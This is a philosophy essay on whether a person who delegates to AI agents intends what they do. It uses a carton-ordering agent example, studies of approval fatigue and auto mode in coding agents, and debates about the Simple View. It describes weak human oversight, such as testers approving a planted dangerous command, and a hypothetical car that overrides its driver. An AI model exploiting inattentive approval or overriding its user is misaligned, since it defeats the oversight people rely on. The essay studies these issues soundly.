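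The scale has two measures, time and complexity. Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and they contain simpler reasons as parts. A plan to drive home, for example, contains turns, lane changes and adjustments of speed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider a vehicle on Mars whose operator on Earth intends to steer it away from a crater. The vehicle responds about 14 minutes later, but they still count the operator's intention as proximal. Only the relative position of the reasons matters, and the transmission delay does not change it.

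If Mara had told the agent on Monday to order 6,000 cartons from Kestrel at 03:12 on Thursday, she would have been in much the same position as the operator, with a delay of 66 hours and 12 minutes. But her actual instruction left the choice of supplier to the agent, which would have made that choice even if it had responded instantly.

Mara is more like the passengers whom Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe. People who take a taxi, a bus or a train plan to reach a certain place by a certain time without committing themselves to a route or a speed, and on a bus or train they can't choose either. On the scale, they have distal reasons but no proximal ones. A passenger on a moving train intends to be travelling now, so the intention is proximal in time, but the scale places it at the distal end because it doesn't specify the route or speed. Mara also leaves the means to others, but she is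 not taking part in the action as the passenger is.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think control requires more than following someone's general plans. They criticize an older model from traffic psychology because it could count people as in control when they are "holding very loose reins". They also argue, from a fatal crash in 2016, that it is not enough for a system to obey detailed commands. A Tesla Model S was on "autopilot" when its sensors failed to recognize a lorry crossing the road. The car hit the lorry, and the driver died. Tesla said in its defence that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly, despite several warnings.

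The car responded to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked in time. But it did not respond reliably to his intention to arrive safely. It could not detect the lorry, and it could not detect that the driver was unready to take over. If it had detected that he was unready, it might have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation can sometimes give people more control. The carton agent has nearly the opposite strengths. It serves Mara's general plan well, but at 03:12 it has no detailed commands from her to obey.

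### Which reasons a system should track

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what someone acts on, such as Alida's belief that it will rain together with her desire to stay dry. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act, so if it is not going to rain, Alida may have no normative reason to take an umbrella. Intentions and plans, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place on their scale, are strictly speaking not reasons.

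Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because the tracking condition gets its appeal from theories of moral responsibility that concern those reasons. On those theories, a drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason but is not in control, because the addict cannot act on the good reasons to stop. Veluwenkamp adds that if normative reasons are the same for everyone, as classical utilitarians believe, tracking them cannot show who is responsible for what a system does. The most plausible solution, on this view, is to use only the tracing condition to determine responsibility.

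Under Veluwenkamp's proposal, the agent ordering the cartons would respond to whatever counts for or against an order, including facts Mara has never heard of. If Kestrel were about to go bankrupt, the agent would buy elsewhere. This might serve Mara better, but the agent's choices would be an even worse guide to what she had in mind.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that systems should track only normative reasons. A gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will gamble away a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. Designers could avoid the problem by limiting which reasons the car considers, so that it never assesses a passenger's choice of destination, but they would then need some other way to decide where to set the limits.

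Kozlovski also argues that good reasons often fail to single out one option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good. If some of the twenty carton orders are equally good, a random pick among them would do. But if Kestrel is cheaper and another supplier is quicker, Mara's reasons may not settle which order is best.

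Kozlovski thinks the proximity scale cannot resolve such cases, because giving each reason a value assumes a common unit that may not exist. This is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that proximity is relative, not absolute. But the scale has a simpler problem with the cartons, which is that all twenty orders serve the same plan and nothing in the plan favors Kestrel. Mara's reasons therefore explain why the subagent placed an order, but not why it chose Kestrel.

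### Control and intention

Tracking a person's reasons is a test of control and does not by itself show what the person intends. In one of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's own examples, a car responds to the most proximal reason available unless that reason conflicts with a more distal one, and it treats a legal duty to rescue as more distal than a driver's plans. John is on his way home when the car reaches the scene of a crash. He knows he ought to stop but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables the controls, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. It has tracked the reasons its designers thought relevant, even though John intended to drive on.

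A system can track the relevant reasons while doing what somebody intends not to do. The reverse happened in the Tesla crash, where the driver intended to arrive safely and the car failed to track that intention.

The Kestrel order fits Mara's aim, but so would the other nineteen. If fitting her aim were enough for Mara to intend an order, she would have intended whichever one the subagent placed. That may be true, but showing it requires an argument about Mara, and the agent's good performance isn't one.

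## Whether the person who delegates forms any proximal intention

The case for saying that Mara has no proximal intention to place the Kestrel order takes three steps.

1. A proximal intention to place this order must represent the order itself, or at least represent ordering now.
2. At 03:12 on Thursday, Mara represents neither.
3. So at 03:12 Mara has no proximal intention to place the order.

Step 1 allows a proximal intention that leaves the means open. Wilma had a proximal intention to save the baby before she knew how, and Mara could likewise intend to order cartons now without having chosen a supplier. Her intention would meet step 1's requirement because "order some cartons now" represents ordering now. Step 1 excludes only an intention that represents neither this order nor the present moment, and nothing would tie such an intention to the Kestrel order rather than to any other order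 that quarter.

Step 2 is more open to doubt, because people keep their intentions when they fall asleep. At three in the morning, someone who went to bed planning to catch the 7:40 train still intends to catch it. Mara's intention to keep the warehouse stocked likewise lasts through Wednesday night. An objector could say that she intends to order cartons when the warehouse needs them, and it needs them now, so she intends to order now.

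That last inference fails. Even Brozzo, who thinks that one intention can last from planning into action, holds that it becomes proximal only when the person realizes that the time has come. Mara never set a time for the order. The software determined that the time had come, and nobody told her.

A better objection is that a proximal intention can also be an intention to continue something already under way. The quarter has begun, and Mara is in the middle of keeping the warehouse stocked, much as a novelist halfway through a book is still writing it while asleep. If so, she may have a proximal intention at 03:12 to keep the warehouse stocked. This is plausible, but the "now" in that intention covers the whole quarter, and the intention would be the same if the subagent had ordered at noon on Friday. It isn't an intention to place an order, so step 3 still holds. The stronger claim that Mara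 has no proximal intention of any kind while she sleeps depends on how one counts long projects.

When the agent places the Kestrel order, Mara knows neither which order it is placing nor that the time to order has come. If she had specified the order on Monday, she would know which order it was, but while asleep she would still have no proximal intention to place it. If she were awake and thinking "it must be about time to order", she could have a proximal intention to order without knowing the supplier. If she read a message at 03:12 saying that the agent was about to buy 6,000 cartons from Kestrel, she would know both which order it was and that the time had come.

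### What Mara intended on Monday morning

The three steps concern one order at one moment, so they do not show that people who delegate never form proximal intentions. At 9:00 on Monday, Mara intended to send an instruction immediately. This intention to delegate was proximal, and it fixed details including which agent to use, what to type and how high to set the ceiling. It started her typing, kept her typing until she had finished, and would have led her to correct the amount if she had typed £400,000 by mistake.

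Her intention to send the message was also part of a larger plan to keep the warehouse stocked. But once she had sent it, the intention had nothing left to start or sustain. Principals therefore have proximal intentions as well as distal ones, because they have to give the instruction.

### Timers and traps

Someone who sets the heating to come on at six and is asleep when it does has no proximal intention at six to light the boiler. This is not puzzling, because the person settled the night before what would happen and when. Someone who sets a mousetrap settles what will happen to a mouse, but not when or to which mouse. Mara did not settle the hour, the supplier or the quantity. In all three cases the person lacks a proximal intention when the event occurs, so this lack is not new. Mara's case is unusual because she settled so little about the event beforehand.

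In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory where a person only presses a button to start each production cycle. In a normal cycle, the robots follow their programmed sequence and produce the expected car. In another, they find that a part is missing, so they change the design and make a substitute from other parts instead of halting. The car works but differs from the blueprint. Calderonio finds it reasonable to hold the person responsible for the first car, but perhaps too much to hold them wholly responsible for the second, which they could not foresee or control. Calderonio also holds that the robots did not decide to adapt, since they were running a program that allowed for adaptation from the start.

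In both cycles, the person's proximal intention is to press the button and start production. The part turns out to be missing only afterwards, so the intention could hardly differ. If the two cars reflect differently on that person, the difference must come from what they had decided beforehand or could foresee. Mara's case doesn't exactly match either cycle, because she had no blueprint that the Kestrel order could depart from, and she used an AI agent so that it could choose.

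### Standing instructions and unnoticed conditions

Suppose Mara had written, "Whenever we have less than two weeks' stock, order more." This is a standing instruction, which leads to an order each time its condition holds. It resembles what philosophers call a conditional intention, an intention to do something if a condition holds.

*Conditional Intentions* (Ferrero 2009) begins by distinguishing two readings of a sentence like "If stock runs low, I will order cartons." Mara could be predicting that she will form an intention when stock runs low, or she could be expressing an intention she already has, with the condition as part of its content. Only the second is a conditional intention. Ferrero argues that this intention is in full force from the start, not suspended until the condition holds. Before stock runs low, Mara must take whatever steps she thinks necessary to be ready.

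The condition makes a difference only when the person takes it to hold. They then have to do what is needed to act, rather than just what is needed to be ready. Ferrero calls an intention "executive" when the person is to act on it here and now. An intention can be executive only if the person takes all its conditions, and everything that makes the act possible, to hold at present.

Now suppose stock falls below two weeks' supply at 03:10 on Thursday, while Mara is asleep. The condition holds, but she does not know it. On Ferrero's account, her intention is still in force and requires nothing new of her, so it is not irrational for her to stay asleep. The intention is not executive either. This supports step 2 of the argument, because even an intention that describes the circumstances exactly does not become an intention to act now just because they arise.

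If Mara were buying by hand and didn't notice a shortage, she wouldn't order any cartons. The agent orders them whether or not she notices, which suggests that her intention is better described as "to have the agent order cartons if stock runs low" than as "to order cartons if stock runs low". Ferrero observes that some conditional intentions leave a person with nothing to do before the condition is met, so that living up to them "comes for free". From Monday onwards, Mara has nothing more to do to carry out her intention, even after stock runs low, because she has already done her part.

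Most intentions also have conditions that nobody states. Ferrero's examples include natural disasters and personal tragedies, which would make a person drop many ordinary plans. People rarely think about these conditions, but they can usually say straight away whether one would matter. Mara's intention is probably conditional on the wholesaler's customers still wanting cartons, although she did not mention this in her instruction. If the largest customer had switched to reusable crates, the agent could act on the written condition even though the unwritten one had failed.

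For this reason, Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that an assistant should weigh the situation, its authority and its own uncertainty, and then decide whether to act, ask, wait or hold back, rather than act simply because a trigger fires. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. A person who acts alone solves it when they realize that the time has come. In the carton case the software has to solve it, and Mara learns what it chose, if at all, when she wakes up.

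### When agents start agents

An AI agent's user need not be a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever or whatever issues the initial request for an agent's services. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialized medical agent, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. Ferreira similarly notes that in a delegation chain, whoever assigns a subtask may not be the principal. Mara is the main agent's user and the main agent is the subagent's user, but Mara is the principal of both agents.

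Mara's proximal intention on Monday was only to write to the main agent. She may not have known that it would start any others. If the subagent had started a further agent to compare prices, her state of mind at 03:12 would have been the same.

A longer chain matters more when the principal is awake and wants to follow the work. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said of subagents' instructions and activities that "you can't really perceive that". An agent in a chain might also request permission from the agent that started it. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, this would count as asking the user, although no person would see the request.

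### From approving each step to setting a policy

Researchers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and an approver deals only with obstacles and consequential actions. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise affect what it does.

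The names on this scale can mislead, because the "consultant" is the AI in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside this one.

Products also differ in what people approve. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some have people approve a whole plan instead of each step, some let them grant permission once for a whole session, and some can run without approval. The table applies five arrangements to the carton case.

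| Arrangement | Closest role for Mara | What she proximally intends | Does this include placing the Kestrel order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Operator | To approve the step in front of her | Yes, if she has read and understood the request |
| Approving a plan | Collaborator or consultant | To approve the plan and let the agent begin | Not at 03:12, though the plan may have named the order |
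| Watching, with power to interrupt | Collaborator or consultant if she can redirect the agent, observer if she can only stop it | To keep watching | No, but she may intend to let the order go ahead |
| Setting a goal | Observer | To send the instruction | No |
| Setting a policy that launches agents | None, if software makes each later request | To put the policy into force | No |

Approving a plan can make Mara's case similar to the timer case. If on Monday she approved a plan from the agent that included ordering 6,000 cartons from Kestrel early on Thursday, she would have a distal intention with most of the means fixed. If she approved only "compare suppliers, then order", her intention would leave the means nearly as open as before.

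Mara might set a policy instead of a particular goal. For example, she could tell the software to start an agent whenever any product in the warehouse runs low. She would then proximally intend to put that policy into effect, perhaps months before anyone thought of cartons.

Feng and colleagues measure how far a designer has built an agent to work without its user, which does not show what the user intends. Two users in the same role can intend quite different things if one reads the agent's requests and the other does not.

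### What a click of approval expresses

Suppose Mara's phone wakes her at 03:12 with the message "Order 6,000 cartons from Kestrel at £1.90 each?" She reads it, thinks the price is fair and taps "Approve". Step 2 is false in this case, because she represents the order and knows that it is about to happen. Her tap has the same effect as pressing "Buy" on Kestrel's website, and she seems to proximally intend to order the cartons.

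A person can approve an action without intending to do it, as a planning officer does when approving a loft conversion. But the loft is the householder's project, whereas the cartons are for an end that Mara set herself. In discussing the Davos sponsorship, Yao suggests that it helps to ask whether the agent ever presented its chosen route to the person to take up or refuse. In this variant, Mara's agent did.

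Now suppose she taps "Approve" without reading. She intends to tap, and perhaps to let the agent take its next step, whatever that is. That is a proximal intention, but like her instruction on Monday, it doesn't distinguish the Kestrel order from the other nineteen. Kestrel would receive the same order whether or not she had read the request, and the record of her tap would look the same. We need to know how carefully people usually read what they approve before we can treat a tap as evidence of an intention to do the approved act.

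Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would accept too, so these rates do not show that people approve without thinking. Another possible explanation is "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve.

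An experiment that Anthropic commissioned separates the two explanations better. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, where carelessness could not damage anything of their own, and Anthropic was comparing them with an automated check that it wanted customers to use. People might be more careful with their own files. Still, it is hard to believe that 910 people intended to run a dangerous command. Most of them probably intended to continue the task and clicked in order to do so.

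Surveys give a milder picture, as expected when people describe their own habits. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. They recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific, so the sample may not be typical.

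General carelessness does not seem to explain this. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% still often approve at least one kind of action without checking it. They examine the product but not every step that led to it. In the carton case, the equivalent would be inspecting every delivery without ever reading an order.

Reading the request may not help if it is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a short, ordinary-looking setup script. Approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, which the person has not seen. Someone who reads the request carefully and approves it has a proximal intention to run the script, but that intention need not represent the act that does the damage. Of the paper's 290 incident reports, 31 involved uninformative requests and 80 involved automatic approval.

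People look at plans more critically than at individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but 3% of permission requests. Part of the gap may arise because plans need changing more often than routine commands do. But it suggests that approving a plan is usually better evidence of what somebody intends than approving a step, even though the step is closer to the act. A person can therefore have a well-considered distal intention about the course of the work and only a vague proximal intention when approving each step.

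### Watching and not stepping in

Many people let the agent proceed unless something looks wrong. Whether they then intend to do what the agent does depends partly on what it takes to guide something without intervening. As Carter recounts, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, and may never adjust either. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car, because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

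If Mara were awake on Thursday, watching the agent's log with a finger near the stop button, she would resemble this driver. She would proximally intend to keep watching, and she would also have a conditional intention, in Ferrero's sense, to stop the agent if something looked wrong. Suppose she sees the line "placing order with Kestrel", thinks about it and decides not to intervene. She intends to let the order go ahead, and because the order serves her own aim, this comes close to approving it.

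If she was looking out of the window when the line appeared, she did not stop the order either, but she formed no intention about it. Her readiness to intervene gives her some control over the work as a whole, but not an intention about each part of it.

A failure to veto is even weaker evidence than a click, because a click requires at least some action from the person, while silence can come from approval, distraction or absence. Mara is asleep at 03:12, so she is neither prepared nor able to intervene, and her silence is not evidence of any attitude toward the order.

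Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people move from approving an agent's actions towards watching it work as they gain experience. It draws on usage records, including those of interactive Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts.

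Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. In either case, more than nine turns in ten pass without an interruption, and the records don't show whether the user was following the work during those turns. The median turn also lasts only about 45 seconds, so Mara's 66 hours without a word to the agent are far outside ordinary interactive use.

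Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents its customers had built, in programming and many other fields. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. This figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of actions in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex, so people were involved less often when the agent had more to decide.

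In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said that they watch and intervene. Nearly two-thirds of the developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only about a third because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch agents seem to pay attention mostly to the direction of the work, which is also what their intentions are mostly about.

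### Rules that put off the decision

A principal who doesn't want to watch can set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some first set four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

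Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. In Ferrero's terms, "allow" comes close to a conditional intention, since the person settles now what will happen if the agent tries to spend money. With "ask", the person settles only that they will decide later. This is nearer to Ferrero's other reading, on which someone predicts that they will form an intention when the time comes.

When asked, they mostly said yes. In this group the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and a person had approved 133 of them on the spot. The group blocked about 20 percentage points less of this overreach than the people who approved each action from the start. No real money or messages were at stake, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary life. But the 133 approvals are a reason not to assume that a standing rule expresses a firmer intention than a click, because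 many of the rules only led to more clicks.

The clicks are becoming less common. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this mode an automated check allows or blocks each action, usually without asking the user. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that this leaves 11%, but still thinks it is a better solution than asking people to confirm actions all day. A developer can now sit at the keyboard all afternoon and have no more of a proximal intention about most of the agent's commands than Mara has about the Kestrel order.

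## Whether an intentional act needs a proximal intention

At 03:12 on Thursday Mara has no proximal intention to place the Kestrel order. If doing something intentionally requires a proximal intention to do it, then Mara does not place the order intentionally, however well it serves her aim. Philosophers disagree about whether a proximal intention is required. Nearly all their examples are of people acting with their own bodies, by playing video games, catching balls or pressing buttons.

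### The Simple View and the Single Phenomenon View

The Simple View, which Bratman named in 1984, holds that to do A intentionally, a person must intend to do A. Someone who intentionally starts a car, for example, must intend at that moment to start it. The view does not require a separate mental event, such as a decision, before each act. It is commonsensical, because someone who is starting a car surely intends to do something, and starting the car is the obvious candidate.

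The Single Phenomenon View requires less than the Simple View. On Mele's version, which Mele and colleagues quote, necessarily, anyone who performs an intentional action has some relevant intention, but a person may do A intentionally without an intention to do A. Bratman used the name more broadly, for any view on which intending and acting intentionally involve one common state, which made the Simple View a special case. Later writers mostly treat the two views as rivals.

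Neither view mentions proximal intentions, but the Simple View comes close to requiring them, since a person who intends to start the car while starting it normally intends to start it now. The Single Phenomenon View leaves open which intentions are relevant, so an intention formed days earlier, with most of the means undecided, might be enough to make an act intentional.

### Two linked video games

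Bratman's argument against the Simple View begins with an imagined case in which he plays a video game and has to guide a "missile" into a target. He is good at such games, but this one is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. He hits the target in the way he was trying to, through skill and not luck. He hits it intentionally, and at this stage a defender of the Simple View can still say that he intended to.

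Now he adds a second game with its own target. He is ambidextrous, so he plays one game with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same low expectation of success, so he must have intended to hit that one too. This is not yet a problem for the Simple View, because people often intend to do things and fail.

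Finally, the two games are linked so that the machines shut down if both targets are about to be hit at once. The player knows he cannot hit both. Hitting either one earns a reward, and since each is difficult to hit, he decides that trying for both is worth the risk of a shutdown. He hits target 1, again just as he was trying to.

*Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* (Speaks, 2004) sets out the argument in numbered premises. With Bratman's point about rationality spelled out, the argument is as follows.

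1. Bratman hits target 1 intentionally.
2. He intends to hit target 1 if and only if he intends to hit target 2, because his attitudes to the two targets are the same.
3. Anyone who intends two things while knowing that they cannot do both is irrational.
4. Bratman is not irrational, because trying for both targets is a sensible way to win the reward.
5. So he does not intend to hit both targets, and by premise 2 he intends to hit neither.
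6. So he hits target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it, and the Simple View is false.

Premise 3 is the consistency requirement that distinguishes intending from wanting. Bratman calls it strong consistency and defends it on practical grounds, because people cannot use a plan they know to be impossible to coordinate what they do.

A defender of the Simple View could say that strong consistency applies only to intentions about the future. Bratman answers that he might have planned the games that morning as part of his day, and the intentions would still belong to that plan once he started to play. We also don't hold beliefs about the present to a lower standard of consistency than beliefs about the future.

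Another reply is that the reward gives the player a good reason to have inconsistent intentions. Bratman thinks the player only needs to try to hit each target, which does not require intending to hit each. Speaks is less sure, because people who accept the Simple View will probably also think that trying to do something requires intending to do it. Speaks also mentions the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every statement in a book and yet reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake. If beliefs that cannot all be true can be rational, perhaps intentions that cannot all succeed can be rational too. The comparison is not very close, though, because the author has hundreds of beliefs and no idea which one is false, whereas the player has two aims and knows exactly how they conflict.

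An objector might also deny premise 1 and say that Bratman intentionally hits only *one of the two targets*. Bratman accepts this description of a different case, in which a person with one gun aims roughly at two targets close together and happens to hit target 1. But in the video games he steers each missile separately by watching its target, and he stops trying for target 1 because he sees that he has hit it. That seems to be enough for him to hit target 1 intentionally.

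A quicker argument against the Simple View, which Bratman does not use, starts from Davidson's example of a typist who tries to make ten carbon copies at once and doubts that it will work. If it does, the typist has made ten copies intentionally. Some philosophers think that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, so on their view the typist did not intend to make ten copies. Bratman finds this requirement too strong. He might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while suspecting that he will forget once he is on his bike.

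### Motivational potential

If Bratman does not intend to hit target 1, he needs another way to connect hitting it with his actual intention, which may be only to try to hit each target. He uses the term "motivational potential" for this connection. Doing A is in the motivational potential of an intention to do B if and only if, given their desires and beliefs, the person could do A intentionally in the course of carrying out that intention. Hitting target 1 is in the motivational potential of Bratman's intention, even though he does not intend to hit it.

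Bratman admits that the term is a placeholder for the conditions a full theory would list for an act to be intentional, and he gives only a rough version of one set. In that version, a person does A intentionally if they want to do A and therefore intend to try, they do A in carrying out that intention and in the way they were trying to, and all this depends appropriately on their relevant skills.

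He then applies the idea to more ordinary cases. A marathon runner knows that the race will wear down their shoes, which are a family heirloom, and thinks about this while running. Bratman would say that the runner wears the shoes down intentionally but does not intend to. The runner never works out how to wear them down, the way they might work out how to get to the track by nine. Speaks finds this example more convincing than the video games, and it does seem less contrived.

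Bratman also considers a basketball player who has to stop on the left foot to take a jump shot. A skilled player does not need to intend that step, because skill is enough to produce it. But if the foot was recently injured and the player notices landing on it, stopping on it is probably intentional.

According to Bratman, the runner's act counts as intentional because people use "intentionally" partly to pick out what someone can be held responsible for. But a person's intentions have to explain how they reason and what they do next. If we let questions of responsibility decide what people intend, we would credit the runner with an intention that explains neither.

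### Catching a ball without meaning to

If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball, you may catch it before thinking about it. In a footnote, Bratman worries that this catch may involve no intention even though, unlike a blink, it is intentional. A general intention to protect oneself from flying objects might explain the catch, but he leaves the question open. If there is no intention in such cases, he would have to limit his view to the central cases of intentional action.

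Ann Bumpus went further in 2001. Mele and colleagues report that Bumpus ties intentions to planning and to reasoning about means, which most intentional acts do not involve. This account still allows for some proximal intentions. For example, Max plans to watch *The X-Files*, keeps the intention until Sunday night, and then intends to turn on the television now. But Bumpus holds that people perform spontaneous acts intentionally without any relevant intention. If so, both the Simple View and the Single Phenomenon View are false.

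George Botterill raised a related doubt in 2010, questioning whether folk psychology has "any clear place" for proximal intentions, since the natural place for intentions is in practical reasoning. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by what they believe, want and intend.

In 2016 Herdova discussed laboratory experiments in which people flex a wrist whenever they feel like it, or press whichever of two buttons they like. Herdova argued that the supposed proximal intentions in these experiments share too few functions with clear examples of intentions to count as intentions. Mele and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the Single Phenomenon View, because the participants may intend to follow the experimenter's instructions. In 2018 Herdova extended the argument to spontaneous acts outside the laboratory and suggested that some intentional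 acts are not caused by any intention. In a more measured 2024 reply to Mele, Herdova argues that intentions do much more than trigger acts, and that other states can trigger at least some intentional acts.

Mele defended proximal intentions in 2019. According to Mele and colleagues, he argued that whether every intentional act involves a proximal intention is partly a question for neuroscience, and that critics such as Bumpus and Herdova apply an unusually demanding standard for what counts as an intention.

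Much of this dispute is about which functions a state must have to count as an intention. Something in the ball catcher started the hand moving and guided it to the ball. If that is enough, the catcher had a proximal intention. If an intention must also settle a question and constrain other plans, the catcher probably had none. Two philosophers could agree about everything that happened in the catcher's brain and still disagree about whether the catcher had a proximal intention, so neuroscience cannot resolve the dispute until we decide what counts as one.

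The button experiments suggest a way to avoid the dispute. A participant who agreed at the start to press a button from time to time has an intention that doesn't specify when to press or which button, and each press carries out that intention. Even if Herdova is right that the participant has no further intention to press the orange button now, this general intention may be what makes the press intentional.

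### What ordinary speakers say

Mele and colleagues tested how people without philosophical training use the words. They recruited U.S. participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In Study 1, 197 people read short stories about everyday acts and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, Beth brakes hard to avoid a dog, and her lunch falls off the seat. In another, Carlos presses whichever of two buttons he feels like pressing while scientists measure his brain waves. In a third, Greg drives over an empty plastic bag that he notices but does not care about.

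Participants rated both "Beth intentionally slammed on her brakes" and "When she slammed on her brakes, Beth intended to do that". The second statement might not clearly ascribe a proximal intention, so in Study 2, with 231 people, Mele and colleagues reworded it so that Beth "had an intention to do that right then". The table gives the mean ratings.

| Act | Study 1: intended | Study 1: intentionally | Study 2: had an intention right then | Study 2: intentionally |
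|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth brakes | 5.94 | 6.32 | 5.76 | 6.07 |
| Beth makes her lunch fall | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Carlos presses the orange button | 6.27 | 6.28 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Carlos produces a brain wave | 2.08 | 2.18 | 2.85 | 2.91 |
| Greg drives over the bag | 4.20 | 4.38 | 4.18 | 4.33 |

The two ratings stayed close even for Greg and the bag, which divided the participants. Across the eight stories, participants treated an act as intentional but not intended, or the reverse, in at most 6% of responses in Study 1 and 5% in Study 2.

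These results count most directly against Botterill, whose doubt was about folk psychology. Most participants said that Beth and Carlos had an intention right then, although neither did any obvious practical reasoning. The evidence against Bumpus and Herdova is less direct. Mele and colleagues conclude only that both use a stricter notion of intention than most people do, and they accept that Herdova could still be right about the laboratory experiments.

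The results don't favour the Single Phenomenon View over the Simple View, since both predict that people who call Beth's braking intentional will also say she intended it. Mele and colleagues reject the Simple View on other grounds, including Bratman's example of the linked video games and experiments by Joshua Knobe. None of the stories was a hard case like Bratman's.

The studies have other limits, several of which Mele and colleagues point out. Participants who read several similar stories in a row may have noticed the pattern and answered accordingly. The stories about Carlos and a similar participant, Debby, did not fully convey how spontaneous such choices are. All the studies' participants were in the same country.

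Ordinary usage is evidence of what people mean by "intentionally", which matters if that is the concept we want to understand, but it isn't evidence of what was going on in Beth's head when she braked. It may also mix description with evaluation. Mikayla Kelley argues that the concept of intentional action serves to focus our evaluation on some of the things people do. If so, people might call the Kestrel order intentional on Mara's part mainly because they think she should be held responsible for it. Nobody in the eight stories delegates anything, so we can only guess what the participants would have said about Mara.

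### Plans that wait for a cue

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes goal intentions, such as the intention to eat more healthily, from implementation intentions, which specify when, where and how to act. For example, someone might plan to go out and buy a salad if they feel hungry at the office. The cue, hunger at the office, then controls the act, which leaves little to decide when the time comes.

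*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes two processes that probably make if-then plans work. The person notices the situation in the "if" part more quickly, and a strong mental link forms between it and the response in the "then" part. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, say that an if-then plan needs a cue the person can perceive, a response they can carry out directly, and a clear link between the two. By this standard, planning to run on Thursday at six is an ordinary plan rather than an if-then plan, because it doesn't tie setting off to anything the person will see or feel.

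A 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants found an average effect of *d* = 0.65, which means that people with such plans did better than the comparison groups by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In the latest large meta-analysis, *The when and how of planning*, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) analyzed 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. The effects were larger when plans had an if-then form and when people rehearsed them or were strongly motivated. Melum and Martiny-Huenger report an effect of 0.43 for the 373 tests in the if-then group.

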